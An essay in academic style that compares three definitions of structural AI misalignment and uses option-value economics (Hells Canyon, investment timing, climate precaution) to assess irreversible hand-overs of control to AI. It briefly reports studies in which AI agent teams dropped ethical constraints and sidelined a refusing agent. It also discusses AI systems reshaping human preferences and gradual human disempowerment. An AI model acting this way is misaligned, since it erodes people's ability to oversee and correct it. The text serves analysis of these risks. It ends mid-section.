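# Irreversibility and Option Value as Reasons to Define AI Misalignment by Loss of Human Control

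## Three ways to define misalignment of an AI-shaped society

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and misalignment usually means a failure to do this. Most research concerns single systems, such as a chatbot that deceives its user or an agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps) that exceeds its permissions. A smaller literature applies these terms to whole societies in which many AI systems take part in work, trade, culture and government. Structural misalignment occurs when a society's AI-shaped systems go against human interests even though no single AI system has that goal.

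If no system has the bad goal, misalignment has to be defined by something else, and one candidate is the loss of people's ability to steer society. This definition doesn't explain why that ability matters. It may matter mainly because it lets people make corrections later. If so, a loss of control that people can soon reverse would be much less serious than one they can't, and it might be better to define misalignment by whether the loss is reversible than by how much control people have today.

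### Harm without a bad goal

Misalignment ordinarily means a gap between a system's behaviour or objectives and a target that someone has specified, such as its developer's intentions (Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*). To find it, an auditor chooses a system and a target and compares them. This method fails when the harm depends on a combination of systems.

Pricing software at German petrol stations is a small example of this. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the market after the software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing patterns. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Someone examining one station's program would see a tool for setting that station's prices, but couldn't tell from it whether local drivers were paying more.

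Teams of AI agents show a similar dependence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks both to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. Ten were consultancy assignments based on US enforcement actions against companies. The other two were software projects, including a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. On average, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Sub-agents reasoned about their own part of the problem and dropped constraints that applied to the whole. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the organisation on a seven-point ethics scale, and still 2.27 points higher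 after the researchers removed every refusal. They claim only that realistic scenarios exist in which a single agent follows its developer's published principles and an organisation of such agents does not. They also chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to ordinary office work.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that misalignment can persist in a simulated population. Each agent leans towards a position and tends to conform. The population can get stuck for long periods in a position that its members individually lean against, and a few hostile agents can push it past a tipping point from which it does not return after they stop. A lean towards a position is much simpler than a human interest, so the result is better evidence of how conformity can produce misalignment than of what would happen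 in any real society.

The auditor's procedure works for a consultancy team treated as one large system, because the team has a brief, but not for a society, which has none. Großmann argues that developers would have to establish alignment again at each level of organisation, and at the level of a society the target is disputed and changes over time. A definition of structural misalignment therefore has to start from either what people get or what they are able to do.

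### Steering capacity

Steering capacity is people's collective ability to notice where society is heading, decide on a change and make it happen, whether or not they are using it. Leonia, New Jersey, a borough of about 9,200 people two miles from the George Washington Bridge, used this capacity to deal with everyday traffic. Navigation apps such as Waze send each driver along the faster route, and on a busy morning that route can run through Leonia's side streets. No app was designed to fill the town with cars, but local police found that more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from one of three highway exits, according to the Associated Press article *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets*. In January 2018 the borough closed about 60 side streets to non-residents during commuting hours, with fines of up to $200, and Waze changed its app to match.

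In August 2018 a state court voided the ordinances because they affected a state road and the state's Department of Transportation had not approved them, according to a later opinion published by New Jersey Courts. Leonia passed revised versions within weeks. The department's commissioner rejected these in 2020, and the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). Citing the department's own counts, she had also disputed that drivers cutting through from the highways accounted for the rush-hour trouble. The town and the state thus disagreed about what the problem was, and the town lacked the legal power to keep its ordinances in force.

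The people of New Jersey had not necessarily lost steering capacity, since state officials examined the evidence and decided against the town. Whether the capacity exists depends on whose it is and what it covers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about control in general. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, through a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Its example at the scale of humanity is the ozone layer, where people detected the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. The three functions in the loop correspond closely to noticing, deciding and making it happen. But the paper treats being in control as an active state, whereas a population that is content with its course and could change it has as much steering capacity as one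 that is changing it.

### The definitions

The outcome definition comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover. In their first footnote, they use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system, whether AI or societal, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. Misalignment is then a system's failure to give people what they want.

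The outcome definition does not refer to control. Kulveit and colleagues use a separate term, disempowerment, for people losing the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In one of their scenarios, people stay rich through capital ownership or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks and general prosperity masks the shift. If those people are getting what they want, the outcome definition gives no reason to call their economy misaligned. A defender can reply that people want influence as well as goods, so losing influence already counts as a failure to satisfy them. This reply works only while people still want influence. AI systems can alter the preferences by which people later judge them, an effect that Großmann calls performative target shift, and a population that has come to prefer being looked after would be getting what it wants.

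For the current-control definition, let S(t) stand for steering capacity at time t and L for a stated minimum level. Misalignment is present when

S(t) < L.

How the society got there and how long the shortfall will last make no difference.

The irreversibility definition needs three further quantities: a period T, a cost c and a small probability e. Misalignment is present when S(t) has fallen below L and

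Pr(S rises back above L by time t + T, at a cost no greater than c) < e.

The period means that nobody has to prove a loss will last forever, which would be impossible. The cost limit excludes recoveries that would themselves be disasters. The probability is based on the evidence available at time t, so later luck does not change the verdict.

Whether a society counts as misaligned depends heavily on these choices, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people have a constant chance per year of regaining lost steering capacity (the recovery rate) and that every recovery costs less than c. Let T be 20 years and e be 5%. At a recovery rate of 10%, the chance of recovery within 20 years is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so the society is not misaligned, however little control its people have now. At a recovery rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 4%, so the society is misaligned. If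 T is 50 years instead, the chance rises to about 9.5%, and the same society is not misaligned. Anyone who applies the definition has to choose T, c and e beforehand and justify the choices.

For a given L, every society that is misaligned on the irreversibility definition is also misaligned on the current-control definition, because both require that the capacity is already gone. The reverse does not hold, because a loss that people have a fair chance of reversing counts as misalignment only on the current-control definition.

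Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use two similar quantities. H_agency(t), between 0 and 1, represents how much influence people have at a given time. Q_agency is the probability that they avoid permanently losing influence, given that a specified hazardous process occurs. In their view, neither a low H_agency nor a low Q_agency proves that an irreversible endpoint has arrived. Proving that requires explaining why no realistic means of restoration remain. The irreversibility definition is less strict because it requires only a low enough chance of recovery within T, so it will cover some societies that later recover. Official usage is already close to this definition for AI systems that escape control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserves "loss of control" for scenarios "with no clear path to regaining control".

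In Leonia the three definitions give different answers. Residents who wanted quiet streets did not get the closures, while through drivers kept their shortcut, so the outcome definition gives no answer until someone decides whose wants count. If L is a borough's power to close its own streets, Leonia was below L, and the current-control definition applies to the borough but not to the state as a whole. The irreversibility definition probably does not apply even to the borough. A better application could meet some of the commissioner's objections, such as a missing certificate from the municipal engineer. New Jersey's longstanding prohibition on "no through street" ordinances, which she also cited, was a harder obstacle, but the state could remove it.

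### Why steering capacity is worth having

People might value steering capacity because it brings better results now. Institutions serve people better when those people can complain, vote and switch suppliers. If that is the only reason to value it, control matters only as a means to good results, and the outcome definition judges those results directly. People would then have no reason to regret losing control to an AI-run administration that served them better than their own choices did.

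A second reason is that people may later discover a mistake. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows until a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related one. Being able to change policy at that point has option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before having to make it. Economists call this form quasi-option value and have a way of calculating it. Lock-in removes this value, because a locked-in state of society, such as a set of rulers, values or institutions, would persist for a very long time even if people came to want it changed.

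The ability to correct mistakes later supports the irreversibility definition, because people can usually still make most corrections after a short loss of control. This support is incomplete, since people may regain their full capacity to steer society and find that something they can't undo, such as the extinction of a species, happened in the meantime. The definition concerns whether that capacity returns, so it doesn't account for options permanently lost before then.

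Steering capacity may also be valuable in itself, as part of people running their own affairs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a similar view, on which losing control over an AI is a psychological harm to prevent "regardless of other consequences". But a psychological harm is still an effect on how people feel, and someone who values control in itself would count the loss even if nobody felt it. If control is valuable in this way, every year without it is a year of harm, whatever happens next, which supports the current-control definition.

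None of these reasons has to be part of the definition of misalignment. A person may think that steering capacity matters only because it allows later correction and still define misalignment as S(t) < L. Capacity can fall short even when nothing needs correcting, and a present shortfall is easier to establish than a forecast. Including the reason in the definition would also make the argument circular. If "misalignment" means irreversible loss, the claim that irreversibility is what makes misalignment bad becomes true by definition, and no case could count against it.

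### Four tests

A definition should first classify cases correctly, matching judgements that can be defended without appeal to the definition. Großmann objects on these grounds to inferring misalignment from results. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system did well by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a criterion based on eventual consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, and it is not obvious at what date to stop counting consequences. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging conduct on what people could have known at the time. The outcome definition avoids it only if it considers just what people are getting now, but then it misses harms that are still to come.

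A definition of misalignment should also let people detect the problem while they can still act. Under the irreversibility definition, a society counts as misaligned only once the chance of recovery has dropped below e, and by then an attempt to recover will probably fail. Defenders of this definition can answer that people should watch the chance as it falls and intervene well before it reaches e. The current-control definition allows earlier detection, but it also produces false alarms over losses of control that would have reversed without intervention.

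Misalignment is hard to measure under all three definitions. Surveys can record what people want, but not whether AI systems have shaped those wants. Steering capacity is hard to observe when nobody is using it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their interval from 0 to 1 is not a calibrated scale and does not specify how influence is distributed among people. The irreversibility definition has the same problems and also requires a forecast of recovery from an event with few precedents.

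Lastly, a definition should identify what is bad about a case, because the remedy depends on it. Suppose AI has taken over most work in a country, and the people who lost their influence are also poor. The outcome definition correctly classifies the country as misaligned, but its reason is that people lack what they want. A government that accepted this diagnosis could pay everyone a generous income and leave them as powerless as before.

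## A dam in a wild valley: how economists value keeping a choice open

Economists developed the idea of option value while studying plans to build on wild land, where nobody can reverse a wrong decision. One plan was for the High Mountain Sheep hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho. Two power suppliers asked the Federal Power Commission, the US agency that licensed such dams, for permission to build it. In 1967 the Supreme Court directed the Commission to consider the landscape explicitly before deciding, as Krutilla and Cicchetti note in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (1972). John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified at the hearings about how to compare the canyon with the dam.

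### What the canyon was worth

The usual measure of a dam's yearly benefit is the money it saves over the cheapest other source of the same electricity. On that measure, High Mountain Sheep was worth $2.9 million a year. Krutilla and Cicchetti then used surveys by the Oregon and Idaho game agencies to estimate what people would lose each year if the canyon flooded. They counted 84,000 days of fishing and other river use at $5 a day, 7,000 days of big-game hunting at $25 and 1,000 days of bird hunting at $10. They added $290,000 because the remaining hunting in the area would be worth less. The total was $895,000, less than a third of the dam's estimated benefit.

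This comparison assumes that both values stay the same for decades, but the economists expected the dam's value to fall and the canyon's to rise. A dam keeps the technology it was built with, while power companies replace coal, oil and nuclear plants with better ones. The cost of electricity from such plants had fallen by about 4.5% a year over the previous two decades. Allowing for further progress cut the dam's gross benefit by only 5 to 10% but halved its net benefit, because the dam was only slightly cheaper than its competitors to begin with. Growing demand for wilderness would make Hells Canyon more valuable, because nobody can make another one.

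In their main case, Krutilla and Cicchetti assumed that the number of visits people wanted would grow by 10% a year at first, and the amount they would pay for each by 5% a year. After 20 years the canyon would be full and the growth in demand for visits would start to slow. With future sums discounted at 9% a year, the dam was worth $13,809,000 in total. Each dollar of benefit from the canyon in the first year stood for a growing stream worth $172.35. The canyon therefore needed a first-year benefit of

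$13,809,000 ÷ 172.35 = $80,122,

and the economists had found about eleven times as much. Under their alternative assumptions the required sum ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000, so the canyon still won easily.

The result depends on demand growing. At a 9% discount rate, a dollar a year that never grows is worth only about $11, so without growth the canyon would have needed about $1.24 million in benefits in its first year, more than the economists found. But steady growth in benefits of about 2.4% a year would have been enough, which is much slower than they assumed.

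In a companion paper, *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) added irreversibility by modelling a planner who can develop wild land but can't restore it. Such a planner should sometimes refuse a project that pays at today's prices, because people will soon want to undo it. In Hells Canyon the dam's advantage was shrinking every year, so the planner should either build at once or not at all. Fisher and colleagues observe that much of the conflict between building and preserving would disappear if people could reverse development.

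They also considered partial reversibility. Developed land sometimes returns to the wild by itself, and they showed how to add the yearly rate at which this happens to the model. Even at a substantial rate, the land may revert much more slowly than people want it back. A society that has lost steering capacity faces the same difficulty, since a likely recovery in a century does little to help it over the next ten years.

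The planner in this model already has a forecast and acts on it. Yet Fisher and colleagues point out that only a decision not to build can be revised if something unexpected happens, such as energy costs starting to rise. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed the option value of the canyon's rare geology and wildlife among the losses they had left out. Their analysis already favored preserving the canyon without it, but they expected option value to decide closer cases.

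### Choosing after learning

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what this freedom to revise is worth. Their planner doesn't know how much people will value a wild area but will learn more later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem using plans for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. This holds even for planners who are neutral about risk, meaning they would accept any gamble with a positive average gain.

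In Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), the argument needs only two periods. In the first, the planner either builds the dam or leaves the valley wild. After the uncertainty resolves, the planner can choose again only if the valley is still wild.

Let B be the later value of building in the second period and W the later value of leaving the valley wild. Both are uncertain at the start. A planner who waits and then chooses with full knowledge can expect E[max(B, W)], where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. A planner who waits but learns nothing has to pick whichever course is better on average, and can expect max(E[B], E[W]). The difference is the option value:

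Option value = E[max(B, W)] − max(E[B], E[W]).

The option value is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without that knowledge. Both terms in its definition are calculated as if the valley is still wild when the second period begins. The option value is therefore what learning is worth to a planner who has already waited, and it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to wait.

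### Handing authority to AI

The same reasoning applies to handing control to AI systems. Suppose people can hand over control now or keep it for one period, and a handover can't be reversed. The numbers here are invented. In the first period, handing over control is worth 10 and keeping it is worth 4, because the AI systems are more efficient. In the second period, having handed over control is worth 100 with probability 0.7, if the systems govern well, or −150 with probability 0.3, if they don't. People who never hand over control get nothing more in the second period.

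| Course of action | Now | Later, if AI governs well (70%) | Later, if it governs badly (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 10 | 100 | −150 | 35 |
| Keep control, learn nothing, then hand over | 4 | 100 | −150 | 29 |
| Keep control, learn, then choose | 4 | 100 | 0 | 74 |

If people will learn nothing more about how the systems would govern, they should hand over control now, because waiting leaves them 6 worse off. If they will find out, they should wait. The option value is 74 − 29 = 45, which is the expected loss that the information lets them avoid, 0.3 × 150. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the option value. If the good outcome were worth 200, people who waited would get the 200 with or without the information.

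The option value also depends on how unsure people are. If the chance of bad government were 40%, a later hand-over would have an average value of zero and the option value would reach its maximum of 60. The option value falls to zero as people become certain that government would be good or that it would be bad.

A large option value doesn't always justify waiting. Traeger shows that a planner has to compare the whole benefit of waiting with the benefit of acting now. If handing over control brought a benefit of 50 in the first period instead of 10, its total benefit would be 75, and people should hand over control at once even though the option value would still be 45.

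So far people have acted on whatever they learned. Suppose instead that when the news is bad they manage to stop the hand-over only with probability q. They might fail because the systems' owners lobby against them or because they have forgotten how to do the work themselves. Keeping control is then worth

29 + 45q,

which is more than 35 when q exceeds 6/45, or about 0.13. On these numbers even a poor chance of acting on bad news justifies keeping control. The threshold rises quickly with the immediate rewards, though. If handing over paid 30 now, q would have to exceed about 0.58. Someone who doubts that people could ever use the option well is in effect setting q close to zero, and at zero the option is worthless.

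Now suppose that people always act on bad news but can also undo a hand-over, at a cost c, before the bad government does its damage. Handing over first is then worth

10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3c = 80 − 0.3c,

which is more than 74 when c is below 20. If undoing is free, handing over first is better by 6 whatever the odds, because people collect the early benefit and can still change course. This agrees with a general result in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, that uncertainty has no effect on when to invest if the investment is reversible. As c rises, the early benefit soon stops being worth the risk. Once c reaches 150, undoing the hand-over costs as much as living with it, and its value is back to 35.

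People may also be unable to undo a hand-over, however much they spend. Suppose trying to undo it costs nothing but succeeds only with probability r. Handing over first is then worth 35 + 45r, and keeping control is better if q exceeds r by more than about 0.13. The choice therefore depends on how much more likely people are to correct a mistake before the hand-over than after it. People who would be equally helpless in both cases gain nothing by waiting.

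### How long a firm should wait

Companies face a similar choice whenever they build a factory or open a mine. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that firms can't recover most of what they invest but can usually delay while they learn about prices and costs. In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck calculate how long to delay. A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project whose value V moves up and down at random. The conventional rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. Dixit and Pindyck's firm waits until

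V ≥ I × β/(β − 1),

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

In this formula r is the interest rate, not the chance of undoing a hand-over. The payout rate δ is the yearly income the firm gives up while it waits, as a share of the finished project's value. The volatility σ measures how widely that value swings in a year. In the standard case r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%. Because r and δ are equal, the terms in r − δ drop out, leaving β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice what it costs.

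Greater uncertainty makes the firm wait longer. At a volatility of 40%, the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost before the firm invests. Higher income from acting shortens the wait. With the original volatility and a payout rate of 8%, the project has to be worth about 1.4 times its cost. Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity. The conventional rule is inconsistent with the data, and the option model satisfactorily explains both the size and the timing of the investments.

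*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the older one, a question their own work did not settle. Traeger shows that the two are different quantities. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being allowed to postpone a decision, over having to make it now or never. In the hand-over illustration, people forced to decide at once would hand over and get 35, so being allowed to postpone is worth 74 − 35 = 39. Arrow and Fisher's figure is higher by 6 because it leaves out the early benefit that people sacrifice by waiting.

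The direction of the effect carries over to political authority. The expected benefits of an irrevocable hand-over should clearly exceed the expected losses, and the required margin should grow with people's uncertainty. We can't apply the factor of two, because it depends on a volatility that investors can estimate from market prices, and no market puts a price on being governed by AI.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses both theories to argue that AI systems are badly suited to making irreversible decisions. In Li's account, a system that maximises expected value treats each decision as a one-off calculation and so commits itself too early. This is a fair criticism of a system that ignores its own later choices. But option value is itself an expected value, so a system that planned over both periods of the illustration would arrive at 74 and wait. The same logic can give a machine a reason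 to leave people in control of its off switch.

### Where the analogy weakens

Keeping control has option value only under certain conditions. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. A decision that is costly to reverse counts as irreversible. A fourth condition is the ability to act on new information, which is implicit in the economists' models because a single planner makes every choice.

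Even when these conditions hold, more caution isn't always better. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need changing when people can develop part of an area instead of all or none of it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised. The effect fails, however, if people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another. These qualifications matter more for societies delegating to AI than for a planner with a single dam to approve, because societies usually delegate one task or office at a time.

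Partial delegation also changes how people learn. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, information arrives while the planner waits. Fishing surveys and power prices come in whether or not anyone builds a dam. But letting AI systems govern something may be the only way to find out how well they govern. If so, refusing all delegation would teach people nothing about this, and keeping control would be worth 29, not 74. A small trial that people can end may teach them more, and it is a better choice than either row of the table that involves waiting. This favours reversible experiments, so it is still a reason to protect people's ability to reverse a decision.

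Another difference is that steering capacity needs upkeep. Krutilla and Cicchetti treat the undeveloped canyon as a gift of nature that costs nothing to provide, apart from the forgone dam. But officials who stop making decisions lose the skill, and a legislature can keep its formal powers after it has lost the staff who could use them. A country that decides to wait therefore has to maintain its option every year. Otherwise, q falls while it waits, and it may discover the bad news when it can no longer respond.

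The canyon also had only one licensing authority, so nobody else could build High Mountain Sheep while the Commission considered it. A government that delays handing decisions to AI may lose trade or military advantage to one that doesn't, and waiting would then be worth less than 4. Delay can also do permanent damage, as it can in climate policy, and then neither acting nor waiting keeps every option open.

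The hardest problem is that AI systems can change the preferences people later use to judge them, whereas a dam doesn't change the planner's idea of a good valley. People under an AI administration might learn about it while it changes what they want, and the option value formula has no term for that change. Because the formula takes payoffs as given, it can't be used to tell whether people's growing approval is a sign that things are going well or that they have become less able to recognise when things are going badly.

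### The valley and the hand-over under the three definitions

Although the dam involved no AI, it is a useful test of the definitions, because flooding Hells Canyon would have been permanent but would have left people free to refuse the next dam. If L refers to a society's general ability to steer, neither the current-control definition nor the irreversibility definition applies. Both would apply only if L covered the specific power to have a wild canyon there. Whether the outcome definition applies could change over time. If the economists' forecast was right, a dam that satisfied most people at first would have disappointed more of them in each later decade.

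In the hand-over illustration, people do give up steering capacity. If the hand-over is irrevocable, the society is misaligned from the first day under both the current-control and the irreversibility definitions, even in the 70% of cases where the AI systems govern well. Under the outcome definition, it is misaligned only in the other 30%, and only once the bad government begins, when it is too late to do anything about it.

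The definitions differ more when people can undo the hand-over at a cost. If undoing it costs 10, handing over first is the better plan, worth 77 against 74, but under the current-control definition the society is misaligned as soon as it follows that plan. Defenders of the definition can reply that a short period of misalignment may be worth accepting, but they then concede that what matters is how the period ends. If the cost limit is at least 10, the society is not misaligned under the irreversibility definition, which agrees with the option-value calculation.

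The option-value argument and the irreversibility definition don't always agree. If undoing the hand-over costs 60 and the cost limit is 100, the society is still not misaligned under the definition, yet handing over first is worth only 62 and was a mistake. The gap is wider when undoing a hand-over is free but may fail. If people who keep control would certainly act on bad news, they should refuse to hand over unless the chance of undoing it is above about 87%. With the probability e set at 5%, as in the earlier example, the society would count as misaligned only if that chance were below 5%. Between those two figures, the hand-over is a mistake according to the option-value argument, but the result is not misalignment under the irreversibility definition.

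## Climate policy: precaution when acting and waiting are both irreversible

The planner in Hells Canyon could keep both choices open by leaving the river alone. Governments deciding how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions can't keep both open, because some of the gas stays in the air for thousands of years and they can't recover most of the money they spend on cutting emissions. The best-known rule for such decisions is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

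This is one form of the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against a harm before they have proof of it. It rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't settle how much to spend. Because of the word "or", serious damage counts even if people can repair it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, quote the phrase as "serious and irreversible", which would cover fewer cases. They call the principle "devoid of practical content" but say its message is clearly that the prospect of better science doesn't justify delaying prevention. Economists have tried to work out when that message is correct.

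### Lasting gas and sunk equipment

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines two mistakes a government might want to avoid. It may allow too much pollution and later learn that the damage is severe, or it may make firms buy pollution-control equipment and learn that the damage is slight only after the money can't be recovered. A government that expects to learn more therefore has reason both to emit less today and to invest less today, but it can't do both because it needs the equipment to cut emissions.

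Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) reports simulations in which irreversible investment in abatement equipment mattered more than the accumulation of greenhouse gases, which had no significant effect. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, take this to suggest that only the irreversibility of the investment should worry policymakers.

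Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, challenged the common view that Arrow and Fisher's argument supports stronger climate action now. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the known mathematical conditions that guarantee the argument holds. They also added learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less today if they expect better information later than if they don't.

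Greenhouse gas can stay in the air for centuries, but Gollier and colleagues point out that this limits people only if they would later want to take gas out of the air. Suppose a country emits 10 units a year and bad news makes it want to emit only 4. It can still do so. The gas's permanence would constrain the country only if the news were so bad that it wanted to emit less than zero, which Gollier and colleagues thought rather unlikely.

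In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (working paper 1998, published 2000), Pindyck calculated how long a government should wait before cutting emissions. In his example, it can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the air does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the stock disappears annually. The harm per ton is as likely to turn out lower as higher than expected, with a volatility of 20%, and the discount rate is 4%. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the harm exceeds $16 a ton, so it should already have acted. Pindyck calculates that it should wait until the harm reaches $32. The threshold doubles, as it does for the firm in Dixit and Pindyck's book, because the formula is the same. At a volatility of 40%, the threshold is about $60.

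If the gas never disappeared, the ordinary threshold would fall to about $10.70 and Pindyck's to about $21.30, which is still above the current harm. Permanent damage brings action forward, but greater uncertainty still delays it, because adopting the policy commits society to the whole future course of reductions, while waiting another year adds only one year's emissions. Pindyck acknowledges that treating every cost of the policy as sunk may be extreme. A government that could repeal the policy and recover most of the money would have much less reason to wait.

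Other economists reached the opposite conclusion by changing the assumptions about damage. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18% of emitted carbon dioxide will remain in the atmosphere for several thousand years. They modelled a catastrophe that permanently ends all well-being and becomes more likely as the gas accumulates. In their simulations, the permanence of the gas generally mattered more than the permanence of the equipment. Pindyck objects that such a risk merely raises the effective discount rate, since people who may lose everything have less reason to care about later years. This is true of a fixed risk, but the risk in Narain and Fisher's model depends partly on emissions, and people can reduce that part.

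If a government postpones its decision, companies may use the time to build coal plants, which are also sunk investments. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2018) considers both polluting and clean equipment and finds that a rising carbon tax reduces early investment in polluting assets. So economists can't decide whether to act or wait just by identifying something irreversible. They have to estimate how bad the damage could become, how much people can still do about it and what else gets built in the meantime.

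### Why better information can justify less caution

Gollier and colleagues compare two societies with the same beliefs about a product that may prove harmful. Only one expects to learn more about the harm before deciding how much to consume in the second period. The precautionary principle would gain support if that society consumed less than the other in the first period.

Expecting to learn gives that society reasons both to consume less today and to consume more. It will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, so its future depends more heavily on what scientists discover. This is a reason to consume less now, just as people save more when their future income is uncertain. But adapting to the news also makes the society better off on average, so it has less reason to worry about the future and can consume more today. A sacrifice made before the news arrives may also turn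 out to have been unnecessary.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. In the standard case, the prospect of learning justifies more caution today only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike gambles over a given proportion of what they have. People below 1 would accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves their consumption. At exactly 1 they would be indifferent, and above 1 they would refuse. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't show whether it is above or below 1. Outside the standard case and its close relatives, they found that the effect can go either way, depending on the risk in question.

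These results don't depend on irreversibility. Gollier and colleagues then added it and found that by itself it always favours caution. In a numerical example, they compared useless research with research that raises the probability of the correct damage estimate from 50% to 70%. With a risk parameter of 0.5, the better research reduced present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people couldn't undo the accumulation. With a parameter of 2, the better research increased present consumption. Adding irreversibility then made the overall effect ambiguous, because irreversibility by itself reduces consumption.

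In a later survey, Gollier and Treich conclude that preserving flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" as a general prescription, although it fits the irreversibility effect. This limits the option-value argument for keeping steering capacity. Expecting to discover and correct AI's harms may reasonably lead a society to delegate more to AI today. But in these models, consumption today can't damage people's ability to learn or to act on what they learn, whereas delegating to AI may damage both.

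### Which irreversible losses count

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, since regulation can also cause harm. Banning a pesticide may reduce harvests, and banning a power station may keep people poor.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed a narrower version of the precautionary principle, the irreversible-harm precautionary principle. Under it, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay for the ability to prevent it later. Sunstein based this on option value. The payment is like the price of a financial option, so regulators shouldn't pay more than the flexibility is worth.

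But he also warned that almost every act is irreversible in some respect. A death can't be undone, but neither can the use of an afternoon, and money spent on precautions is no longer available for hospitals. People sometimes call a loss irreversible because it can't be undone, and sometimes because it is so serious that nothing could compensate for it. A temporary famine may justify much more precaution than a small permanent loss.

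Campaigners and industries can use this ambiguity to their advantage. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, observe that several groups may exploit a lack of scientific evidence to promote their own interests, and that the precautionary principle can serve protectionism. An AI company could call a year's delay irreversible, and its opponents could say the same of a year's deployment. Both would be right in some respect, but they would still have to say what people could no longer do afterwards and how much that ability is worth.

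### Learning about AI by waiting or by using it

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different recommendations, largely because learning works differently in each. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a more productive one, such as generative AI. They call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses. Sectors using it at that point may be unable to switch back. In their example, secondary schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed students' learning.

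A planner in this economy should adopt the technology in a sector when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss.

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. The lasting loss covers both the damage and the forgone output of the old technology. If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one, so the case for delay in this model depends entirely on irreversibility.

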